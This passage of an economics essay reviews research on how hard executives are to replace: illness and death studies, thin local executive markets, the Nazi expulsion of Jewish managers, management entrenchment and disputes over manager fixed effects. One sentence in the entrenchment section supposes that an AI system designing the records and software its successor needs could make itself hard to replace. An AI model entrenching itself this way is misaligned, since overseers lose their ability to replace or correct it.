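If trouble at a firm can put its leader in hospital, anyone comparing the leader's sick and healthy years will blame the illness for a decline that came first. Business trouble does seem to affect leaders' health. The consultancy Korn Ferry's article *The Hidden Cost of Executive Leadership* describes a study of 1,900 chief executives of large corporations, which found that leading a firm through a severe slump in its industry shortened their lives by an average of 1.1 years.

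Being chief executive may do little harm to a person's health in ordinary times. *CEO Health and Corporate Governance* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg, 2020) compared Swedish executives who became chief executives with rivals at the same firm who did not, and found that the health of the two groups developed similarly.

The Danish economists tested several versions of the objection:

- **Stress.** They kept only the illnesses that medical research does not regard as stress-related, and the results held. Firms whose leaders later went into hospital had also not been doing worse beforehand.
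- **Convenient timing.** Leaders might put off treatment until business is slow. The results were similar for the deadliest diseases, for which few people would wait.
- **Hurrying back.** Leaders of thriving firms might leave hospital early, which would make long stays look more harmful than they are. The economists therefore predicted the length of each stay from the share of all Danish patients with the same diagnosis who stayed a long time.
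- **Medical bills.** Danish taxpayers fund more than 95% of hospital spending, so the cost of treatment cannot explain the fall in profits.

Diagnosis helps predict how long a chief executive will stay in hospital. In the 2012 draft, 33% of chief executives' stays for tumours lasted ten days or more, compared with 8% of those for diseases of the urinary and genital organs. Using diagnosis to predict length of stay raised the estimated loss for ten days in hospital to about one percentage point, 2.5 times the draft's main estimate, though with much more uncertainty.

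This last method deals only with how long leaders stayed in hospital, so it cannot correct for the possibility that a failing firm caused the illness. The stress test and the normal profits before the illness are fairly strong evidence against that possibility.

### When a relative dies

An earlier working paper by the same three economists, also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (2010), covers 6,753 deaths among Danish chief executives and their close relatives, including 1,015 chief executives, 733 spouses and 282 children. Like a hospital stay, a relative's death leaves the chief executive in the job but with less time and concentration for it.

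Firms' average return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points when the chief executive died and by 0.7 points when a relative did. Each figure is the change from the two years before the death to the year of the death and the year after, minus the change in the firm's industry. These firms normally earned about 7.75% on their assets, so the losses amount to roughly 22% and 9% of profits.

The median losses in Denmark were much smaller, at 0.47 points for a leader's own death and 0.15 points for a relative's. The economists could not tell sudden deaths from expected ones. The fall after a death probably understates the full loss, because some firms must have had time to prepare and others may already have suffered from the leader's illness.

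In a small firm, a relative who dies may have worked in the business, so the economists looked at relatives who were unlikely to have worked there. When a leader lost a child under 16, returns fell by 2.4 points, although there were only 68 such cases. When a relative aged 75 or over died, returns fell by 0.6 points, about as much as when a younger relative died. The leader's distraction is therefore a more likely cause than the loss of the relative's work.

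Deaths of board members and their relatives had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that the chief executive is special, because most board members do not run the firm from day to day. The hospital study's comparison of chief executives with other senior managers is more informative.

The losses lasted for the year of the death and the two years after it, and then faded. It remains unclear how quickly successors catch up, because this estimate combines leaders' own deaths with a far larger number of relatives' deaths, after which the same leader gradually recovers from grief. When the paper considered only the deaths of leaders, their spouses and their children, a gap was still visible three and four years later. If successors did catch up within three years, most of the replacement loss would be a temporary cost of the changeover.

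### Where the losses were largest

In the final hospital study, the losses were larger when the leader was young or highly educated. They were also larger in fast-growing firms, family firms, firms without a board, and industries that employ many highly educated people.

These patterns do not show which leaders are the most able. The 2010 paper explains why with a simple formula, in which performance P is the product of a leader's ability a and effort e. When effort changes by Δe, performance changes by

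ΔP = a × Δe.

Suppose one leader's full attention is worth $1 million a year to the firm, and illness takes away 10% of it, so the firm loses $100,000. Another leader's full attention is worth only $500,000 a year, but a harder recovery takes away 30% of it, so that firm loses $150,000. The second firm loses more even though its leader's attention is worth half as much.

Young leaders may therefore be more valuable, or they may lose more working time when they are hospitalised. The large losses in firms without boards could come from how those firms distribute authority. If nobody else is allowed to approve a loan or settle a dispute, even a mediocre leader's absence will be expensive.

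The 2012 draft also found that profits, sales and investment all fell in fast-growing industries, while in slower-growing ones profits fell but sales and investment showed no consistent decline. The economists therefore suggested that leaders in slower-growing industries contribute more by controlling costs than by expanding the business.

### Milder illness and larger companies

Most illness never puts a chief executive in hospital. Keloharju and colleagues used Swedish records of prescriptions and specialist treatment as well as hospital stays. The records covered three million people, including 25,000 who had been chief executives between 2006 and 2015. They predicted from each person's conditions how many days of sick leave someone in that state of health would normally take. The predicted number was 70% higher for the general population than for chief executives of the same age and sex.

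When a chief executive's health was worse by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between people), the firm was 6% to 7% less likely to buy another company or open a new plant. Investment was 2% lower and sales growth 4% lower. The April 2020 draft found no statistically significant link with profitability, although it estimated lower profits. Because most of the conditions in these records are chronic ones that people can work with, the draft suggests that the Danish losses after hospital stays should not be assumed for every leader in poor health. It does not contradict the Danish estimates for serious illness.

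American evidence suggests the opposite effect on profits. *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies* (Aktas, Boone and colleagues, 2019) examines 60 cases at listed companies in which the chief executive fell seriously ill or a close relative fell ill or died. Compared with similar firms, these companies cut research spending by 0.75% of assets and capital spending by 1.84% of assets, and paid out more to shareholders. Their operating performance and share prices improved.

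Aktas and colleagues favour the explanation that leaders who expect to leave sooner become more willing to drop wasteful projects. But their sample may make these leaders look better than they were, because it excludes 16 cases in which the company replaced the chief executive within a year, and these could include the worst illnesses. Cutting research also raises reported profits straight away, while any harm to new products takes longer to appear. Still, at a large company, a leader's illness may change what the leader wants to do as well as how much work gets done.

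The Danish firms were much smaller, with average sales of about $25 million a year in the 2012 draft, and most were privately held. A large listed company usually has a finance director, division heads and a board that can share the work. The 2010 paper found losses in all five size groups, from 0.94 points in the smallest fifth of firms to 0.77 in the largest. But most firms in the largest fifth of Danish limited companies would still be small by the standards of an American stock exchange, so the result is weak evidence about a company with 50,000 employees.

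### Absence and replacement

A firm has no time to appoint a successor during a short illness. The final hospital study found no unusual hiring or firing of senior managers around the chief executive's stay, so existing staff presumably covered the work. The fall in profits therefore measures the value of the executive's attention with that cover in place. The loss from replacing the executive can be much smaller or much larger, as two invented firms illustrate.

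| Profit, as an annual rate | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at work | $1.72 million | $1.72 million |
| Leader away for a month | $0.86 million | $1.60 million |
| Settled successor in charge | $1.70 million | $1.30 million |

At firm A, only the chief executive may sign contracts, so work stops when she is ill. A successor with the same powers would do almost as well, and replacing her would cost $20,000 a year after the handover. At firm B, the main customers buy because they trust the chief executive personally. They will wait a month for his return, but many would leave if he were gone for good, and replacing him would cost $420,000 a year. A researcher with only the hospital evidence would wrongly conclude that firm A would lose more by replacing its chief executive.

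Firm A's figures are close to what the Danish averages imply. If a hospital stay of five to seven days results in 32 extra missed working days, the leader is away for about 15% of a 220-day working year, and the firm loses 7% of its annual profit. It therefore earns at roughly half its usual rate during the absence. The calculation is crude, because some of the loss probably arises after a weakened leader returns to work. It would not hold for a year-long absence, because a sensible owner would have appointed a replacement long before the year ended.

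Firms also lose money when people whom nobody calls indispensable are absent without warning. Rettl, Schandlbauer and Trandafir (2025) found in *Employee health and firm performance* that a severe flu season among a Danish firm's staff lowered its return on assets by 0.15 points. They equate this with two to three extra days of absence for every employee, or with a three-day hospital stay by the chief executive. The second comparison is doubtful, because it assumes that every day in hospital does equal harm, and the 2012 draft found no measurable loss from stays of one to four days. The flu hurt small firms most, probably because they had fewer people who could fill in.

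Bennedsen and colleagues found in their 2012 draft that hospital stays of thirty days or more did not harm firms significantly more than stays of five to twenty-nine days. They suggest that some firms may have reorganised to limit the damage during the longer stays, but there were too few of these to be sure.

A ten-day hospital stay raised the chance that a firm would have a new chief executive in the following year by about 0.6 percentage points, from a normal rate of 4%. The economists think owners were responding to the leader's reduced capacity, although some leaders may have chosen to retire. Profits fell by almost the same amount at firms that kept their chief executive, so the changes of leader did not cause the fall.

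## Which leaders are hard to replace, and why

Firms differ greatly in what they lose with a leader and in who is available to take over. A two-person start-up may lose its owner, best engineer and main salesman when one person dies, while a bank in a large city can choose a new leader from hundreds of experienced candidates.

### Founders and first employees

Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied what happened to Norwegian start-ups when a founder died. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used tax records of 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015. They counted anyone who held at least 10% of a firm at the start as a founder, and about 1,500 of these founders died. They used the firms' yearly accounts to track performance before and after each death.

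Growth and profitability both fell, and the damage lasted. Small start-ups suffered mainly because more of them closed, while larger ones mainly lost growth, with sales falling by about 60% on average. Even start-ups more than eight years old had a major setback, so founders still matter once a firm is running.

Early in the project, the economists paired each of 341 firms whose founder and majority owner had died with a similar firm whose founder was still alive. The University of Warwick reports that sales fell by 60% but employment by only 17%, and that most firms showed no sign of recovery four years later. Sales may have fallen further than employment because the staff stayed but could not bring in business as the founder had.

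These firms averaged two employees in their first year, so a founder's death often removed much of the workforce along with the leader. It also passed the founder's shares to heirs, who may have preferred to close the firm. The 60% figure therefore overstates what a firm would lose if a founder handed over management but stayed on as an owner and adviser.

Becker and Hvide also looked at the deaths of managers who had not founded their firms, to see how much of the harm came from the changeover itself. Founders' deaths did significantly more damage. Any change of manager causes some disruption, but firms whose founder died seem to have also lost something specific to the founder.

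People who never led the firm can also be hard to replace if they were there at the beginning. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used records linking workers to employers at all American start-ups to study premature deaths among "early joiners", employees other than founders who worked at the firm in its first year. They found that losing an early joiner reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing a later joiner caused only a small and temporary decline. An early joiner's death was less likely than a founder's to end the firm, but it reduced the firm's size by about as much.

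Their explanation is that young firms keep much of what they know in a few people's heads. *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2021 summary of an earlier draft, lists expertise, relationships with customers and entrepreneurial vision. Founders may also choose their first employees more carefully than later ones, in which case some of the difference reflects ability. Either way, job titles are a poor guide to who is hard to replace in a young firm.

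Replacing a founder can improve a start-up's performance. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) examined American start-ups financed by venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. In a simple comparison, start-ups that replaced their founders did worse, but this may be because struggling companies are more likely to change leaders. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes that 14 states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire, regardless of how any particular start-up was doing. Using only this variation, Ewens and Marx found that replacing the founder improved performance.

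The result applies to founders whose replacement depended on whether an outsider was available. It also assumes that the new laws affected start-ups only by changing the supply of executives, although a law that frees executives to move may free engineers as well. Still, it is compatible with the Norwegian evidence. The Norwegian firms could not choose when their founders died, and they lost everything the founders knew. Investors who replace a living founder can wait until they have found a good candidate and ask the founder questions afterwards.

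### Where successors are scarce

An established company with salaried managers can usually hire from outside, but some companies have far more candidates within reach than others. Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2023), in *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, used Italian social security records to measure the effect of this difference. They identified 1,076 executives who died at age 60 or younger between 2005 and 2015. In Italy, "executive" is a legal category covering about 1% of employees, so many of these people ran only part of a company.

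Of the executives who came from another firm, 35% had worked in the same industry and the same commuting area. If they had moved at random, less than 2% would have. The economists therefore treated each combination of area and industry as a separate market and counted the executives in it. Prato is a centre of the Italian textile industry, so a textile firm there has many candidates nearby, while a chemicals firm has few.

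Firms' return on assets, normally about 4%, was on average about 0.8 percentage points lower over the year of the death and the next three years. This estimate compares each firm with its own usual results and adjusts for what happened in its industry and area in the same years. Nearly all of the loss occurred in thin markets, those with few executives. Returns fell by 1.8 points in the half of firms in thinner markets and by a statistically insignificant 0.1 points in the other half.

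| Time since the death | Change in return on assets, thin markets | Change in return on assets, thick markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | −2.1 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
| 1 to 3 years | More than 1.5 points lower each year | Close to zero |
| 4 years | −1.2 points (just short of significant) | Close to zero |
| 5 years | No clear effect | Close to zero |

Executives' knowledge of their own firms is probably not the main reason they are hard to replace. Deaths in thin markets hurt profits, but deaths in thick markets barely changed them, even though executives there had spent almost as long in their firms (9.5 years on average, compared with 10.6 in thin markets).

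Sauvagnat and Schivardi also estimated how the loss varies with the number of executives in the market, N:

change in return on assets = −3.36 + 0.464 × ln N.

The formula gives a loss of 2.7 points in the median market, which has four executives, and 0.7 points in a market with 340. The loss reaches zero only at about 1,400 executives, and hardly any Italian market is close to that size. But the formula forces the effect to follow a smooth curve. When the economists estimated each fifth of the sample separately, they found a loss of 2.7 points in the fifth with the thinnest markets, a smaller loss in the next, and no loss they could distinguish from zero in the other three. Once a market has a fairly modest number of candidates, having more seems to make little difference.

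Small firms were the most vulnerable. In a market with four executives, separate estimates imply a loss of 5.3 points for firms with one executive and 1.6 points for firms with more than one.

After a death, firms in thin and thick markets restored the number of their executives at about the same pace, so empty posts do not explain the difference between the markets, but the firms differed in whom they hired. For a market with four executives, the estimates imply that someone appointed in the year after a death was 21 percentage points less likely to have a university degree than the firm's usual recruits, and 13 points more likely to leave within three years. Other firms in thin markets paid their own executives about 0.5% more in the following year, which suggests that the firm that had lost an executive was trying to hire them.

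The economists explain this with a model of a firm that receives job applications at random intervals. In a thin market, where applications are infrequent, turning down a mediocre applicant may leave the post empty for a long time, so the firm accepts a weaker candidate than it would in a thicker market. It can replace that person when someone better applies, but each replacement costs C in severance pay and disruption.

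Suppose the present executive adds b a year to profits and the best possible candidate would add B. If the discount rate is r and the yearly chance that an executive dies is δ, the change is worth making only when

(B − b) ÷ (r + δ) > C.

With r at 5%, δ at 1% and a replacement cost of €1 million, a sensible owner would replace an executive only if the best candidate were worth over €60,000 a year more. Some leaders therefore stay because replacing them is expensive, even when the board knows that somebody better is available.

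Executives are also easier to replace when the firm has notice. When an executive retired, returns in thin markets fell by about 0.5 points for two years, compared with about 2 points after a death. Firms usually know about a retirement in advance, so they have time to search. The comparison is imperfect because retirees are older than the executives who died and may already have handed over much of their work. But it suggests that much of the loss after a sudden death comes from the lack of notice, and that a board can avoid that part of the loss by planning a replacement.

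The local supply of executives may matter less for founders. An earlier version of *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, based on just over 500 deaths, found no significant difference between firms in towns and in the countryside. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because whether a firm is in a town is a much cruder measure than the number of executives in its industry and area. The Norwegian result would also make sense if firms could not hire a replacement with the founder's knowledge and contacts anywhere.

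### When many managers go at once

The Nazi persecution of Jews removed many senior managers from German business within a few years. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) traces what happened to the companies that had employed them. It uses the regime's early definition, which classed anyone with at least one grandparent who had practised Judaism as Jewish. Managers of Jewish origin held about 16% of senior posts at the 655 companies listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange in 1932. Deutsche Bank forced out its chief executive, Oscar Wassermann, by June 1933, and by 1938 almost no Jewish managers remained at any of the listed companies. Many emigrated. The Nazis murdered most of the German Jews who could not, including the former Commerzbank executives Albert Katzenellenbogen and Ludwig Berliner.

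Of the 655 companies, 408 had at least one Jewish manager. On average, these companies had fourteen senior managers, three of whom were Jewish, and they lost 22% of their senior management. They could not replace these managers by hiring similar people from one another, because the persecution had excluded Jewish managers everywhere.

Huber and colleagues compared companies by the share of their managers who were Jewish in 1932. They did not use the dates of the dismissals, because a company in difficulty might have dismissed people sooner. Until January 1933, the share prices of companies with more and fewer Jewish managers moved in parallel. Afterwards, the share price of the average company that had employed Jewish managers fell by about 10% relative to those of companies that had employed none. The gap was 11% in July 1943, when the data end.

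Dividends at these companies fell by about 7.5%. Return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points, though only 289 companies published enough figures for the calculation, and only for 1931, 1936 and 1940. Huber and colleagues estimate that the expulsions reduced the total market value of the listed companies by 1.8% of Germany's gross national product.

Other anti-Jewish measures might have caused these losses, for example if customers or officials avoided companies with Jewish managers. The economists therefore repeated the analysis on 171 companies that the regime favoured, such as those whose managers had supported the Nazi party, and found an effect at least as large. They also examined companies that the public regarded as Jewish, often because of their founders. Share prices of those companies began to fall only after 1935 and had recovered by 1943, once non-Jews had taken them over,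 whereas share prices of companies that lost Jewish managers fell in 1933 and did not recover.

The loss depended heavily on which managers a company had lost.

| Share that Jewish managers accounted for in 1932 | Change in share price if the share is of university-educated managers | Change in share price if the share is of connections to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | −5% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |
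| 20% to 80% | −19% | −16% |
| Over 80% | −46% | −22% |

A connection here is a seat on another company's board. Jewish managers held five such seats on average, compared with two for other managers. Long management experience made no clear difference once the economists accounted for education and connections. The affected companies filled the vacant posts, but five years later they still had fewer graduate managers and fewer connections than before, relative to other companies. Losing managers below the top rank lowered share prices by about as much as losing those at the top.

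These figures do not measure what a company would lose by replacing one person. Dividing the 10% fall by three managers would assume that each loss does the same damage whatever happens to the others. If two people know a company's bankers, the company can manage without either one, but it may lose a loan if both leave. A single departure would probably cause less than a third of the total fall, because colleagues could cover and the company could recruit from the whole market.

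### Leaders who make themselves hard to replace

The people discussed so far did nothing to make themselves hard to replace. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how a leader can deliberately increase the replacement loss by spending the owners' money on manager-specific investments, which are worth more under the present manager than under anyone else. In one example, a railway company has spare cash. The owners would be better off with a dividend, but the chief executive is unusually good at running railways and prefers to spend the money on the track. The more the company invests in the railway, the more it needs someone who is good at running one.

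In their model, a manager of ability a who invests I produces profits of a × B(I), where B rises with I but ever more slowly. The firm's value before the manager's pay is therefore

V = a × B(I) − I.

The incumbent has more ability in this line of business than the best replacement. Pay is a fraction of the difference between the profits the two would earn, because the board knows what it would lose by making a change. The incumbent also owns a share s of the company, and so chooses the investment that maximises

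pay + s × (V − pay).

Suppose the incumbent's ability is 10 and the replacement's is 9. The incumbent owns 10% of the company and receives a third of the difference in profits. Let B(I) be 2√(3I), with all amounts in millions of dollars. The railway is worth most, before pay, if it invests $300 million, but the incumbent does best if it invests $507 million.

| $ million | Invest 300 | Invest 507 |
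|---|---|---|
| Profits under the incumbent, before the cost of the investment | 600 | 780 |
| Profits under the best replacement | 540 | 702 |
| Profits lost by replacing the incumbent | 60 | 78 |
| Incumbent's pay | 20 | 26 |
| Owners' value after the investment and pay | 280 | 247 |
| Incumbent's pay plus 10% of the owners' value | 48.0 | 50.7 |

Overspending gains the incumbent $2.7 million and costs the other owners $29.7 million. Shleifer and Vishny point out that a manager can do great damage in pursuit of a fairly small gain.

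Once the railway has spent the $507 million, it cannot get the money back. A replacement would then earn the railway $78 million less than the incumbent and save only $26 million in pay, so the board is right to keep the incumbent even if it has realised that the investment was a mistake. But $18 million of the loss from replacing the incumbent exists only because of what the incumbent chose to build. Economists who studied the company after the incumbent's sudden death could measure the loss correctly without discovering its cause.

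The method works only with commitments that a successor cannot undo. Hiring extra staff gives a manager little protection, because the next one can dismiss them, whereas a specialised plant that nobody wants to buy lasts for decades. Personal promises can serve the same purpose, because employees and suppliers who rely on a manager's unwritten word have a reason to leave when the manager does. Shleifer and Vishny mention the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left the company.

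People far below the top can also make themselves hard to replace. A secretary may arrange the files so that nobody else can find anything, and a plant manager may always be in the middle of a project that only he can finish. An AI system that designs the records and software its successor would need could create the same dependence, whether or not it aims to.

Shleifer and Vishny also use the theory to explain why a company's shares might rise when its leader dies, even though the board was right not to dismiss them. A dismissed leader can take loyal customers to a competitor. If the leader dies, the company may keep those customers and no longer has to pay the leader. This could explain some of the price rises that Jenter and colleagues found after the deaths of older chief executives. Differences in salary were too small to explain those rises, but pay in the model also includes company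 aircraft and wasteful pet projects.

The theory would explain why companies often lose market value when they buy other businesses and almost always gain it when they sell off divisions, since it predicts that managers will overpay for businesses that make them more secure. But managers might buy businesses simply because they enjoy running larger companies, and Shleifer and Vishny concede that this simpler explanation would be extremely difficult to rule out. Their model shows that a leader can profit from becoming harder to replace, but not how often leaders do this or how much of the loss in the studies of deaths comes from it.

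Owners can make the tactic less attractive. Many companies give each division a fixed budget and reject projects that would earn only slightly more than the cost of borrowing, which limits how much a manager can commit before anyone has seen the results. Boards can also appoint someone with no attachment to a particular line of business. Shleifer and Vishny add that generous severance pay may help. It makes a dismissal more expensive, but a leader with less to fear from dismissal has less reason to spend the company's money on preventing it.

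## Whether executives carry a measurable effect from firm to firm

If an executive affects a firm's results, part of that effect should reappear at the next firm the executive joins. Researchers can test this by following executives who change employers, but not by studying deaths and hospital stays, because those studies observe each leader at only one firm.

### Separating the manager from the firm

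Bertrand and Schoar used an equation of this form for each firm in each year:

outcome = firm constant + year constant + adjustments + manager constants + error.

The outcome may be a measure of performance, such as return on assets, or a policy, such as how much the firm borrows. The firm constant captures whatever stays the same about the firm, and the year constant captures conditions that affected every firm that year. The adjustments account for things that change, such as the firm's size. Each manager's constant, called the manager fixed effect, applies in every year that the manager works at any firm in the sample.

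Suppose Adams runs a firm called North for five years and then a firm called South for five. Baker succeeds Adams at North, and Adams succeeds Clark at South.

| Average return on assets | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 9% (Adams) | 7% (Baker) |
| South | 5% (Clark) | 8% (Adams) |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that business conditions were the same in both periods and that only Adams gets a constant. North earned two points more with her than without her, and South three. Her constant in the regression is the average, 2.5 points. North's own constant is then 6.75% and South's is 5.25%.

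If Adams had stayed at North for all ten years and earned 9%, nobody could tell her contribution from the firm's. A firm that normally earns 7% with a manager who adds two points would produce the same figures as a firm that normally earns 10% with a manager who subtracts one. If she had run North for five years and then retired, economists could calculate a constant for her, but it would also include the effects of everything else that happened at North in those years. Bertrand and Schoar estimated constants only for managers they could observe in at least two firms.

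Even a move doesn't fully isolate an executive's effect. Adams looks good partly because Baker and Clark did worse, and either of them may have been unusually weak or unlucky. It is also hard to separate the effects of executives who work together. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, points out that people who were at the same firms in the same years get the same constant, because each firm has only one profit figure for all of them.

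A manager can also have a large constant without carrying anything from one firm to the other. If North had earned 9% under Adams and 3% under Baker, while South earned 5% under both Clark and Adams, then Adams would have made a difference of six points at North and none at South. The regression would still give her a constant of three points. Researchers therefore also need to check whether a manager's results at the two firms are similar.

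### The original estimates

Bertrand and Schoar combined data on the chief executives of the 800 largest American firms from 1969 to 1999 with data on the five best-paid executives at 1,500 listed firms from 1992 to 1999. They kept managers who had spent at least three years at each of two firms. This left about 600 firms and just over 500 managers, of whom only 117 had moved from one chief executive's post to another. Most of the others started as finance directors, division heads or other senior executives, although 113 of these became chief executives when they moved.

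They then measured how much better the equation fitted once it included the manager constants. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of variation the equation explains, adjusted downward for each constant added.

| Outcome | Firm, year and adjustments only | With chief executives' constants | With all managers' constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Operating cash flow relative to assets | 34% | 39% | 39% |
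| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| Leverage (reliance on debt) | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Overheads relative to sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |

Adding a constant for each manager improved the model's fit for every outcome. The chief executives' constants did not improve the fit for leverage, though, and most of the improvement for acquisitions came from the constants for other executives, mainly division heads and chief operating officers.

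The estimated differences between managers were large. A manager who ranked above three-quarters of the others raised return on assets by about three percentage points, and one who ranked below three-quarters of them lowered it by about three. At a firm with $1 billion of assets, that gap is worth about $60 million a year.

Luck must account for some of that gap. The firms appear in the data for about eleven years on average. Even if every manager were equally good, a rough calculation from the published figures would put the quartiles at about plus and minus 1.7 points, assuming each manager spent five of those years at each of two firms and each year's luck was independent of the last. Luck that lasted for several years would push the quartiles further apart.

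Bertrand and Schoar checked whether managers had similar results at their two firms by comparing each firm's figures during the manager's tenure with what was expected. For each point that return on assets was above expectations at the first firm, it was about 0.3 points above them at the second. The link was weaker for operating cash flow, at about 0.2 points, and much stronger for dividends and cash holdings, at 0.7 to 0.8. So managers seemed to carry their financial habits from firm to firm more reliably than their effect on profitability.

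Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether the second firm was already changing before the manager came. They repeated the calculation as if each manager had joined three years early, using only the years before the real arrival. The link almost disappeared, falling to 0.02 for return on assets. This is good evidence that the changes came with the new manager. But Bertrand and Schoar concede that a board might have decided on a change and waited for the new manager before starting it.

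### When nobody chose the departure

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tested whether executives carry a measurable effect from firm to firm, using a large panel of listed American firms. They compared exogenous departures with endogenous ones, which the firm's circumstances or the board's wishes may have influenced.

If leaders have strong personal styles, a successor may borrow or invest much more or much less than the predecessor did. These increases and decreases would largely cancel out in an average, as with share prices after deaths, so Fee and colleagues measured how much the changes varied from firm to firm. The spread was normal after exogenous departures but wider than usual after endogenous ones.

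*Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011) contains the three economists' own summary of an earlier version of their paper, which covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. They treated departures due to death, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement as exogenous. They found no significant abnormal changes in the growth of assets, investment, leverage or profitability after these departures.

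The profitability result seems to conflict with the finding by Jenter and colleagues that return on assets changed more at firms whose chief executive died suddenly than at comparison firms. The results may differ because the studies included different kinds of departure. A firm whose leader retires or falls slowly ill has time to prepare a successor, so including such cases would dilute any disruption caused by sudden departures.

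Leaders may have a style of their own even if policy changes only by an ordinary amount after one dies. A board that is happy with a cautious leader will probably look for another cautious one. As Bertrand and Schoar note, when a firm's best strategy stays the same, a new manager's style may continue the old one's. Either explanation is reassuring for a firm that has to replace its leader, because the firm could evidently find someone who would run it in much the same way.

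Fee and colleagues also looked for personal style among chief executives who had changed employers. According to Carow, they could not confirm the strong correlation that Bertrand and Schoar had reported between a manager's first and second firms. They concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to the next.

### Why the standard test finds too much

Fee and colleagues also objected to the F-test, the usual way of deciding whether manager constants matter. An equation with more constants will always fit the data at least as well, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

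F = [(R²₂ − R²₁) ÷ q] ÷ [(1 − R²₂) ÷ (N − k)].

Here R²₁ is the share of variation explained without the manager constants and R²₂ is the share explained with them, neither adjusted for the number of constants. q is the number of manager constants, N is the number of yearly records, and k is the number of coefficients in the full equation, including all constants. If the managers make no difference, F should be close to 1.

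Suppose adding a constant for each of 500 managers raises the share of variation explained from 80% to 82% in 6,600 records, and the full equation has 1,100 coefficients. Even meaningless constants would be expected to raise the share by about 1.7 points. But the F-statistic is 1.22, and with this many records chance would produce a value at least that high only about once in a thousand tries, so a researcher would conclude that managers matter.

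That conclusion holds only if each year's luck is independent, but a firm's figures tend to stay high or low for several years. A firm that borrows heavily this year will probably do so next year, whoever is in charge. A constant that covers a manager's five consecutive years at one firm can fit such a run well even if the manager did not cause it. To address this, Bertrand and Schoar allowed for errors that persist within a firm and repeated the analysis using one average for each manager's years at a firm.

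Fee and colleagues tested the method by taking chief executives who had changed firms and assigning them, in the data, to firms where they had never worked. The constants remained statistically significant, and did so again when the economists replaced the firms' real figures with random numbers that drifted from year to year as company accounts do.

Ten years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results and generally found weaker effects. They then ran a placebo test in which they randomised managers' spells, the periods each spent at a particular firm. The randomised data generally gave results as strong as the real data. According to Carow, they examined 14 outcomes for three groups of executives and found significant effects more often in the randomised data than in the real.

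The correlation between managers' first and second firms is not good evidence of a manager effect either. Jarosiewicz and Ross randomised the spells, placing managers at firms they could not have influenced, and found similar correlations. Bertrand and Schoar's own check had kept each manager at the right firm but moved them to an earlier period.

These results seriously weaken the claim that managers explain four or five points of the variation in firms' results and policies. Random assignment should have removed most of the explanatory power of any real personal effect. Jarosiewicz and Ross leave open the possibility that managers have a style, and suggest that it may be too complex to detect in financial statement figures.

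### Can random assignment hide a real effect?

Carow partly defends the method. He created 10,000 artificial datasets, each covering 100 firms over 15 years, in which every individual really did affect the firm's results. When he randomly reassigned people to firms, the personal effects were still statistically significant in 8,774 of the datasets. A critic who relied on that significance alone would have wrongly dismissed the real effects in most of the datasets as noise.

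The opposite mistake was also common. The test found significant personal effects in 2,489 of another 10,000 datasets, in which firms differed from one another but individuals had no effect. In most of those 2,489, few people changed firms, so the estimates for people who never moved included differences that were due to their firms.

Carow therefore recommends comparing how much of the variation the personal effects explain before and after the reassignment. Researchers should also repeat the comparison on an artificial outcome with known personal effects, using the same people and careers, to learn how large a drop to expect if the effects are real.

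He ran this test on 4,076 members of the supervisory boards of 156 listed German firms. When he added artificial personal effects to the data, random reassignment reduced the explained share in 90 of 100 runs. With the firms' actual return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital), it increased the share in all 100. Return on assets and share returns also failed the test. These boards averaged 14 members and supervised the managers instead of running the firm, so the results are weak evidence about chief executives.

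The defence also does not clearly vindicate the original study, because Carow found that random reassignment was most misleading where few people moved, and Bertrand and Schoar had estimated constants only for people who had moved.

### Boards that want a change of course

Other researchers continued to find large effects with the original method. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, followed 1,683 managers who moved among 1,675 American firms between 1992 and 2016. They studied beta, which measures how strongly a firm's share price responds to movements in the whole stock market. Adding a constant for each manager raised the adjusted R² for beta by 7.16 percentage points.

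A manager at the lower quartile reduced beta by 0.20 and one at the upper quartile raised it by 0.16. For a firm that started with a beta of 1, a 10% fall in the market would mean a fall of about 8.0% under the first manager and 11.6% under the second. Beta changed as soon as the new manager arrived, and the change lasted.

Schoar and colleagues also report that 43% of the manager constants were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone should produce about 5%. Carow warns against this comparison, because the number of false positives depends on how many people move and how many managers each firm has. The immediate change in beta is harder to dismiss, but it could reflect what the board wanted, since Schoar and colleagues acknowledge that boards may choose managers whose taste for risk suits their plans. They also acknowledge that managers who move may have stronger styles than those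 who stay.

Bertrand and Schoar tried to rule out the possibility that boards hiring managers to suit a plan explained all of their results. If boards choose managers to suit the firm's changing circumstances, the manager constants will partly reflect those circumstances, and should grow when the equation stops adjusting for things such as the firm's size and profits. Bertrand and Schoar removed the adjustments, and the constants hardly changed. But a plan to sell half the factories might not appear in any of those figures until the new manager carries it out.

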